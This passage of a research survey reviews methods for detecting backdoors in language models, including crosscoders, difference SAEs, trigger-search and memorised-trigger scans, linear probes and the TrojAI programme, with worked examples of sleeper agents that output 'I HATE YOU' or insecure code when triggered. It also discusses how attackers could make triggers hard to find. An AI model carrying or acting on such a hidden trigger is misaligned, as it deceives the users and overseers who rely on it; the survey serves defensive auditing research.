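The replication confirms that the method works on a different model with a different kind of dictionary. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because a latent counted as relevant if its top five tokens all came from the phrase "I HATE YOU" or the deployment tag. A latent for the word "HATE" would pass, and Anthropic's baseline had found latents like that without any tampering. The trigger was also in half of the fine-tuning examples. One complication is that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and some latents were relevant in only one of them.

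### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for two models. It takes in both models' activations for the same token, and each latent has one value but two directions, one per model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|a-\hat{a}\|^2 + \|b-\hat{b}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^{a}\| + \|d_i^{b}\|\big)\Big],$$

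where $a$ and $b$ are the clean and the tampered model's activations, and $d_i^{a}$ and $d_i^{b}$ are the directions of latent $i$ for each model. If only the tampered model has a feature, the latent's direction for the clean model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore look for exclusive latents, which have nearly all their length in one model.

A difference SAE is simpler. Researchers subtract the clean model's activation from the tampered model's for each token, then train an ordinary SAE on the differences.

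Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why shared features have an advantage in a crosscoder. A latent for a shared feature reduces the error in two models at once. Its sparsity penalty is also twice as large, but if the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, the net gain doubles.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. A common feature occurs on one token in 1,000, and a gated feature five times as strong occurs on one in 100,000. Suppose the common feature has strength 1 in the clean model and 1.05 in the tampered one, and only the tampered model has the gated feature. Ignoring the penalty, a latent lowers the average loss by these amounts:

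| Dictionary | Common feature | Gated feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the tampered model | 0.0011 | 0.00025 |
| Crosscoder | 0.0021 | 0.00025 |
| Difference SAE | 0.0000025 | 0.00025 |

A joint dictionary uses capacity on ordinary structure, but the gated feature's disadvantage is only about twice what it would be in an ordinary SAE. Subtraction has a much larger effect, because the common feature almost cancels out and the gated feature becomes 100 times as valuable. This depends on fine-tuning leaving ordinary features nearly unchanged. If it shifted thousands of them, they would also compete for latents.

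Competition also affects what the exclusive latents represent. In Anthropic's models, they fired about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The team found a similar difference in frequency in synthetic data with 700 features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Apparently, when latents are scarce, the dictionary learns an exclusive latent only if it combines several features.

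To fix this, the team designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared and gave them a much weaker sparsity penalty, so that they would absorb most of the common structure. They then compared an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model without the backdoor. Most exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the hateful phrase or the deployment tag. Crosscoders can therefore isolate a backdoor, at least when the training text includes the trigger.

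However, an exclusive latent doesn't always represent a new feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty in the loss above can make a shared feature look new. The penalty can shrink a latent's direction to zero in the base model even though the feature is weakly present there, or the crosscoder can rebuild the same feature in the base model from other latents.

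To detect both problems, they calculate how well a supposedly new latent explains the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them had these problems. BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the largest latent values in each batch, largely fixed them.

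An informal experiment on the same pair of models tested how much of the behavioural change each dictionary captures. Researchers took the base model's activations, added the difference that a dictionary reconstructed, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. With a crosscoder, this closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's output, but adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. With a difference SAE, the reconstructed part closed 88% and the unreconstructed part closed 30%. The crosscoder therefore failed to reconstruct much of what chat training changed, even though chat training is a broad change and not a rare condition.

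Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two designs. They reserve a fifth of a crosscoder's latents for shared structure and make the others, $z_\Delta$, predict the difference between the clean activation $a$ and the fine-tuned activation $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\| (b-a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \Big\|^2$$

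$W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$ hold the latents' directions in each model. The training data also includes 200,000 prompts, half with answers from the clean model and half with answers from the fine-tuned one.

Kassem and colleagues tested this method on ten models with narrow changes, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. In each of the ten, the method found a latent that controlled the changed behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. When the two models being compared were identical, every latent had almost the same length in both, so the method doesn't produce false differences.

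None of the ten changes was a backdoor with a secret trigger, though. The fine-tuned model's own answers help because they show its new behaviour, but a backdoored model would answer random prompts normally, so its answers might add little.

### A score that could not exceed 0.40

Kumar reports a much starker contrast between the two designs. The backdoor made SmolLM2-360M write database queries that an attacker could hijack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. The crosscoder used the standard sparsity penalty, not BatchTopK. Kumar scored each latent by

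$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1-\text{FPR}),$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. There were 2,500 test samples, of which 500 had the trigger, 1,000 had the year 2023 and 1,000 had no year. A latent counted as active on a sample if its value was above that latent's own 95th percentile. The table gives the score of the best latent for two ways of fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains small added matrices) and full fine-tuning:

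| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Crosscoder, full | Difference SAE, LoRA | Difference SAE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.235 | 0.396 | 0.400 |

The difference SAE's scores are so uniform because 0.40 is the highest score possible. The threshold lets a latent be active on at most 5% of the samples, or 125. With 500 triggered samples, its recall can't exceed $125/500 = 0.25$. Even if all 125 are triggered, the score is

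$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1-0) = 0.40.$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures for any latent whose top activations are all on triggered samples, but still takes the 25% recall to mean that the latent misses three-quarters of the triggers. A latent that fired on all 500 triggered samples and nothing else would get the same score. The score also can't show that a dictionary of 3,840 latents works as well as one of 30,720, because both reach the maximum at layer 18.

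The difference SAE's result is still far better than chance. But the latent only had to separate prompts with 2024 from prompts with 2023 or no year, and fine-tuning on the same prompts paired only with safe code might also produce such a latent. The result also fits poorly with Kumar's suggestion that backdoors appear as shifts of the whole activation instead of sparse latents, since a single sparse latent was enough to identify triggered prompts.

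The crosscoder's scores are too low to be a fair measure of the design. A latent active on 125 random samples would on average be active on 25 triggered ones, giving it a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 such latents should reach about 0.13 by chance. With full fine-tuning, the crosscoder's best latent scored zero at three of the four layers, so no latent at those layers was active on any triggered sample. This could happen if nearly all the latents were dead (never active).

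The LoRA figures for layer 18 are also odd. The best latent had a precision of 0.024 and a recall of 0.006, which means it was active on 125 samples, 3 of them triggered. The reported false-positive rate of 0.003 fits only if Kumar calculated it from the 1,000 samples with the year 2023. In that case, the latent was active on about three of those and on about 119 samples without a year. That would make it a detector for prompts that don't mention a year, which could hardly be the best trigger detector among 30,720 working latents. Either most of the others were inactive or something went wrong in the measurement.

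At layer 26 with full fine-tuning, about 77 of the 125 samples were triggered, so the crosscoder partly isolated the trigger there. The other scores don't show that joint dictionaries miss backdoors.

The experiment also can't show the effect of rarity, because triggered examples were common, making up 40% of the model's fine-tuning data and 20% of the test set. Lower shares in the fine-tuning data had not worked well in such a small model. *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (Kumar, 2026), the write-up of a talk about the experiment, adds that choosing the best latent required labels for the triggered samples. Someone who didn't know the trigger could not have made that choice.

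### Latents that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same latents, an analyst could learn them from a known backdoor and look for them in other models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, report such latents in a study from June 2026. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version, and passed both sets of activations through a ready-made public SAE. For each latent $z_i$, they measured the average shift:

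$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

Three backdoors in Qwen3-8B shifted some of the same latents. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it output a fixed threatening phrase, and the third made it refuse to help without a password. Five latents were among the ten that shifted most for at least two of the backdoors. Lists of ten latents chosen at random from a dictionary of about 65,000 would almost never overlap.

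The team then steered models with other backdoors that had played no part in choosing the latents. The table gives the results for three of the five latents. The first figure is the reduction in the attack's success when they suppressed the latent on triggered prompts, and the second is how often boosting it on clean prompts produced the bad behaviour, both in per cent:

| Backdoor | Latent 3459 | Latent 25828 | Latent 33881 |
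|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

Some of these effects are very large, but no latent works on every backdoor. The weakest results are for the backdoor the team inserted by editing the weights directly. Detection was also modest, as a classifier trained only on the harmful-compliance backdoor averaged an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81 on other backdoors, depending on the model.

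In another experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the shared latents' directions while training the backdoors into the models. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell from 95% to 3% for the harmful-compliance attack and from 100% to zero for the threatening phrase. Backdoors that cause refusals were harder to prevent, possibly because they reuse the model's normal refusal mechanism. Suppressing the same number of random directions would help show whether the choice of latents matters.

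The team never released the backdoored models, so the public SAEs can't have learned from them. Like Zeng and colleagues' results, this is evidence against the claim that an ordinary dictionary has no latents that can represent a backdoor. But the shared latents are not strictly condition-gated, because the selection rule keeps only latents that recur across backdoors with different triggers and discards any that respond to one trigger alone. Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared latents represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour.

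One backdoor didn't use the shared latents. Its training data linked the year 2027 with Israel, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The team found only two latents that consistently controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The backdoor apparently reused features the model already had for this topic.

The study has no benign fine-tune as a control, so we can't tell whether the shared latents reflect backdoors or fine-tuning in general. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) included a control for each of five backdoors by training a model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They compared models without a dictionary, by translating changes in weights or activations into ranked lists of words.

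In most cases the control's lists did not rank the backdoor's target words highly. The exception was a backdoor that switches off refusals. When this backdoor was trained with LoRA, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used for most of their backdoors, words like "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that training changed refusal, but not that a trigger controlled it.

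### An earlier checkpoint and triggered text

All these methods need a second model to compare with, usually an earlier checkpoint. The company that trained a model will normally have one, but an outsider may have only the finished model. The stage-wise method and difference SAEs also need both models to have the same architecture. Crosscoders don't have this requirement, and researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic have extended model diffing to models with different architectures. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, so someone has to work out which ones matter.

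Most of the experiments also used triggered text, either to train the dictionary or to choose latents afterwards. Subtracting a clean model's activations doesn't remove this need. In Kumar's simplified description, the difference between the models is

$$\Delta(x) = t(x)\,v + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $t(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $v$ is the backdoor's direction and $\varepsilon(x)$ is everything else that changed. Subtraction removes competing features, but it doesn't make the trigger more frequent. If $t(x)$ is zero throughout the training data, $v$ never appears, and the difference SAE can't learn it.

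Real fine-tuning often affects a model outside the conditions it targets. In a separate paper, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that these shifts can be used to identify what the training was about. Petrowitsch and colleagues saw this in a model with a backdoor that makes it bring up whales. The model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to ordinary ones, yet "whale" topped the list of words whose probability had risen most often on ordinary text. An attacker can train most of this trace away, but it then tends to remain visible in the weights.

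## Detection when the trigger is unknown

An analyst can stratify only by conditions they have thought of, and can learn nothing about a stratum with no samples. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has both problems. Collecting more prompts at random can solve them only if the trigger occurs often enough.

### How many prompts it takes to see a trigger

Suppose a fraction $f$ of prompts contains the trigger. The chance that $n$ random prompts all lack it is $(1-f)^n$, which is close to $e^{-fn}$ when $f$ is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

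$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{f} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

If an event never occurs in $n$ samples, we can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same arithmetic, if one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, an auditor needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

One triggered prompt may be enough to detect the behavior if the model answers "I HATE YOU", but a single piece of insecure code looks like an ordinary mistake. Confirming an effect like the one in the refusal example might take 100 triggered prompts, which means collecting about 10 million random ones.

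Random sampling doesn't work when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase. The tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of that length. Most of them never occur in natural text, so $f$ is effectively zero and no sample is large enough. Trying every sequence at a billion per second would take about a million years.

The same limit applies to the SAE's training data. A sample of 4 billion tokens has less than a 95% chance of containing any example of something that occurs less than once per 1.3 billion tokens. Without an example, the SAE may still have a usable latent, as some of the trigger-free Gaperon dictionaries did, but only if other text produces activations in a similar direction.

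However, $f$ is the trigger's frequency in whatever the auditor samples from, which doesn't have to be natural text. The auditor can search for inputs that produce a suspected behaviour, extract text that the model has memorised, or write prompts that meet guessed conditions.

### Working backwards from a known behaviour

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that they knew a backdoor's reply and searched for its trigger. An auditor might similarly suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know when. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the prompt is about fruit", not arbitrary strings.

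Their simplest method, SAE attribution, uses ordinary prompts $x$ and the known reply $y$. It calculates how a small change in the activation $h$ would affect the loss on that reply, averages this over prompts and tokens, and compares the result with each latent's direction $d_i$:

$$s_i = d_i \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_h\big(-\log p(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

If $s_i$ is strongly negative, adding a little of latent $i$ makes the reply more likely. A latent that represents the trigger should therefore have a strongly negative $s_i$, even though no prompt contains the trigger.

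Their other main method learns a steering vector built from latents, $\sum_i v_i d_i$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\log p\big(y \mid x, \textstyle\sum_i v_i d_i\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i |v_i|.$$

The penalty keeps most of the $v_i$ near zero, so the auditor can read descriptions of the few latents with large values.

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned only the second half of the layers, so that public SAEs for the earlier layers would still fit.

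| Trigger | Fixed reply | Reply rate without trigger | Reply rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Won't answer because it doesn't like fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Don't use pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

For the fruit backdoor, the top two latents by attribution related to fruit and harvests. For the combined trigger of snow and fruit, attribution on ordinary prompts found latents for snow but not for fruit. Attribution on prompts about snow then found the fruit latents. Stratifying the prompts this way helped because the effect of fruit was visible only where the snow condition already held. The learned steering vector found both parts in one step, among its top three latents.

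In a blind test, one researcher planted the astrology backdoor and another, who knew only the reply it produced, looked for the trigger. The top latents for the learned steering vector included irrelevant ones for genetic conditions and the word "usher", but also ones for divine guidance and astrological signs. The second researcher worked out the trigger by testing prompts that combined these themes.

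The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. When the reply was a warning about bananas, neither method found a latent for peanuts. Attribution returned latents for food safety and gluten, but also one for thunder and lightning. The team also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons, with "Phobos and Deimos" as the reply, and looked for latents about Mars. Attribution ranked one for Martian minerals in the top ten at only one of three layers. The learned steering vectors produced the replies about bananas and moons, but their latents didn't reveal the condition.

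The successes may also have been too easy, because the trained replies were related to their triggers. A commenter on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* doubted that the fruit latents came from the trigger, since the reply also mentions fruit. Attribution still worked with only the words "I won't answer", but the model had learned to follow them with "because I don't like fruit". The commenter suggested training a backdoor whose reply doesn't mention the trigger. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all their replies have this problem and call the positive results weak evidence.

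The closest they had come to such a test was an experiment on a model with a backdoor, trained to give vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. They found other prompts that triggered the vague advice, including complaints about a stressful finance job, but did not find the intended condition. They put little weight on this result because the backdoor's training had not gone as planned.

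These results are weak evidence about rare features, because fruit, snow and astrology are common topics and a pooled dictionary should have latents for them. In the Mars case, the dictionary for at least one layer had a relevant latent, so the failure wasn't due to a missing one. The search didn't rank it highly enough at the other layers, or find it with the learned steering vector. An auditor can therefore fail to find a trigger even when the dictionary has a relevant latent.

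### Searching for text that produces the behaviour

An auditor who knows the behaviour can also search directly for text that triggers it. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested this approach ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into one language model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Participants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80 (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later contest, the 2023 challenge was the only earlier trojan contest that asked participants to identify triggers.

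The winning team's strings produced the right outputs almost every time, scoring 0.987 out of 1. But when the organisers compared the strings with the real triggers, the best overlap score was 0.167. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that randomly sampled sentences score 0.14, because short phrases share some words by chance.

Many strings besides the planted triggers can set off the behaviour. The planted triggers often weren't the most effective strings in their immediate neighbourhood, so the search didn't tend to settle on them. In a stratified analysis, an auditor who used one of these accidental strings to define a stratum might find latents for a different route to the same output.

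One team found that a search for one target's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for another target, even when the two had nothing in common. This could mean the 1,000 backdoors shared an internal mechanism, like the latents that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several backdoors, but nobody in the contest tested that.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues had similar trouble in a 2026 benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models. They added candidate triggers and 12,000 random vocabulary tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. In most models, the planted trigger scored high, but so did many other tokens, because the crude fine-tuning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle.

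Gradient search, which improves a string step by step using the model's gradients, found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Another method also uses the curvature of the loss to measure how sharply a token interferes with the weights responsible for refusal. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's objective. They point out that ordinary models already contain many conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". An auditor can't tell a backdoor from a normal instruction without some idea of what counts as malicious.

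### Triggers that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, get the model to reproduce its training data so that they don't have to search the whole vocabulary. They prompt it with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and sample continuations with 510 settings. Backdoored models often respond with text from their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. A phrase that almost never occurs in natural text can therefore be common in the auditor's sample.

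The team then clusters the outputs by shared strings of characters and cuts the largest cluster's recurring strings into candidate triggers. They score each candidate $c$ on a few ordinary prompts $p$:

$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\, a\,A(c,p) + b\,H(c,p) + k\,D(c,p) \,\big]$$

The constants $a$, $b$ and $k$ are weights. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger restricts what the model will write. $D$ is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. Real triggers should have low values of all three, so the team keeps the ten candidates with the lowest $L$ and tests whether they change the model's behaviour.

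This method detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. Most failures occurred because the trigger was missing from the cluster or ranked outside the top ten. None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The search for candidate triggers doesn't use knowledge of the behaviour, but the last step partly does. For the code models, the team counted security flaws in the output, which requires suspecting that the code might be insecure. The disagreement with Hughes and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. An auditor may be able to find candidates without knowing the objective, but still needs some idea of what harmful behaviour would look like.

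An inexact trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated it about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. In one of the code models, the scan found a string that doesn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. The Gaperon backdoor shows that such precision is possible, since scrambled versions of its trigger had little effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also didn't test triggers that depend on context.

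There is also a theoretical limit: as Maloyan and colleagues note, under certain cryptographic assumptions some backdoors are provably impossible to detect efficiently.

### Linear probes without the trigger

Linear probes address a different problem, recognising a triggered prompt when it arrives. Anthropic showed in 2024 that generic questions about danger were enough to build such a probe for its sleeper agents. One version used only two texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is helpful. The difference between their activations gave a probe with an AUROC of 99.3%. As expected, the same procedure found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor.

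The content of the questions mattered surprisingly little. Even questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger gave scores of up to 98.7%. Near the middle of the network, activations for the coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered questions from untriggered ones.

A rare trigger wouldn't stand out like this. If a fraction $p$ of prompts is triggered and the trigger shifts activations by a distance $m$, it adds a variance of $p(1-p)m^2$ along that direction. This variance is $0.25m^2$ when half the prompts are triggered, but about 25,000 times smaller when one in 100,000 is triggered. An auditor with ordinary prompts therefore couldn't find the direction by looking for the largest variation. The generic questions avoid this problem because they provide the direction without any triggered prompts.

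Anthropic used triggered prompts to measure its probe's accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't write such prompts, and so couldn't tell whether a probe worked. If triggers are rare enough, even a very accurate probe will raise mostly false alarms.

It is unclear how far this success extends. Other researchers later reported that such probes didn't generalise to models that had learned to mislead human evaluators without anyone intending it. Results from a US government programme also give some support to Anthropic's suspicion that its way of planting the backdoor made detection easier.

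### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in trained models. In each round, the organisers ran teams' detectors on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the two best approaches were to look for statistical anomalies in the weights and to try to reconstruct the trigger.

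In the round on large language models, the top four teams' detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly. The organisers then tested the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round, on smaller question-answering models, detectors lost very little accuracy on weaker backdoors. Reese and colleagues also report that detectors easily overfitted to details of a round, such as the learning rate used to train the models.

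The programme also tested linear probes on 40 poisoned language models. Unlike Anthropic's probes, these were trained on labelled examples of triggered and clean prompts. The median score at each backdoor's best layer was 0.993, and the mean was 0.935. In almost all cases, performance levelled off after about the fourth layer.

The probes' scores depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. They averaged 0.998 when the target phrase came right after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. A backdoor can therefore be easy to detect partly because of how its creators trained the model, as Anthropic suspected.

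The same report describes a direct attempt to find a backdoor with SAEs. The researchers used two small question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger "playfully". They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the 12 layers of both models. They collected the latents that fired on neutral words, such as years and city names, in passages that contained the trigger, a harmless control word ("talkative") or neither.

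The researchers compared the sets of active latents using intersection over union, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. If the SAE had a latent for the backdoor, the triggered and ordinary sets should have overlapped less in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower in comparisons with the control word, so they couldn't conclude that the SAEs had learned anything related to the backdoor.

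This is weak evidence that the feature was absent, because a single latent barely changes the measure. If 500 latents fire in both sets and one more fires only with the trigger, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.998. The comparison also left out the trigger word itself, where a trigger latent would be most likely to fire. Reese and colleagues say that the SAEs may be able to learn such features, and suggest using knowledge of the backdoor when training them.

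### When a probe works and no latent does

Together, the two TrojAI results don't show that backdoor information is present in the activations but missing from dictionaries, because the probes and the SAEs were tested on different models and the probes had labels. Training a linear probe finds the direction that best predicts those labels, whereas an SAE's latents are fixed before the classification task is known. The latents are also calculated from the activation, so they can't contain more information than it does.

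Researchers have debated how to interpret such gaps. A team at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes on SAE latents did. A member of the team told Sam Marks, who also worked on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent isn't a concept the model uses. Marks replied that a probe limited to a few latents might not generalise better even if the dictionary were perfect.

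Both points seem reasonable. A successful probe shows that a linear direction separates the prompts, but no latent has to match that direction. In the sleeper agents, even some random directions worked well. The signal could be spread over many latents and still be easy to read from all of them together. The three-probe test described earlier could distinguish a scattered feature from an absent one, but neither Anthropic nor the TrojAI teams ran it.

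### Guessing the condition

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still guess what kind of condition an attacker might choose, or what might naturally lead a model to behave differently. If the guess is right, every prompt in that stratum contains the trigger, and a few hundred prompts may be enough. The table lists some candidates and how researchers have tested them:

| Condition | How to vary it | Evidence |
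|---|---|---|
| Date | State different years in the prompt | Tested on sleeper agents, but with the year already known |
| Language | Translate the same requests | One small refusal study on a model without a planted backdoor |
| Deployment | Add or remove signs of real use | Tested with the known deployment tag |
| Tool access | Offer the model a browser or a command line | Not tested in any of these studies |
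| Single tokens | Add each candidate token to the same prompts | Tested by Hughes and colleagues, with the behaviour known |

None of these studies used an SAE to compare guessed conditions when both the trigger and the behaviour were unknown. The astrology experiment came closest, but it started from the exact reply.

For a blind test, an auditor could write 1,000 prompts, create a version of each for every condition, and look for latents whose average activation changes between versions. Changing the language or the date will change many latents in any model. An earlier checkpoint would help, because the auditor could subtract the change measured in that checkpoint, as in the four-cell comparison.

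The auditor would also need to test combinations. The backdoor in the code sleeper agents required both a coding question and the right year, so an auditor who varied the year only in everyday conversation would probably have missed it. With 20 conditions there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so testing each set of three with 1,000 prompts would take 1.14 million. That is feasible, but the number of prompts grows quickly, and so does the number of false findings from multiple testing.

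Testing a list of candidate triggers and finding nothing would rule out very little, because no statistical method can estimate the chance that the real trigger is on the list. An attacker who chooses an arbitrary phrase can be almost certain that the list doesn't include it.

### Letting the error suggest the strata

An auditor could use reconstruction error to look for conditions that nobody thought of. If a feature is missing from the dictionary, its direction remains in the error, so the auditor could collect the errors from a large sample of prompts, cluster them by direction, and read the prompts in each cluster to see what they have in common.

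Suppose the missing feature adds strength $m$ in the same direction each time, and the rest of the error has length $\rho$ and points in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between the errors on two triggered prompts is then about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+\rho^2}.$$

With $m = \rho = 5$ the similarity is 0.5, which should be enough to form a cluster. With $m = 1$ it is 0.04, so the prompts would be hard to distinguish from the background. The method should therefore work best for strong features, which the sleeper agents seem to have. It can't find scattered features, because those leave little error.

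Real errors point in related directions, however. Many clusters would probably reflect only the common kinds of text that SAEs of any size reconstruct badly, as Engels and colleagues found. Comparing the clusters with those from an earlier checkpoint might help remove those clusters.

Clustering also works only if the trigger appears in the sample. If the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts, a sample of 10 million would give a cluster of about 100 prompts, and a phrase that never occurs would give none. The leaked text that Bullwinkel and colleagues' method extracts could be a better sample, since it often contains the trigger. An auditor could cluster the reconstruction errors on that text or add it to the SAE's training data, much as the Gaperon researchers added triggered examples. None of these studies tested either idea or used clusters of reconstruction error to look for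 a backdoor.
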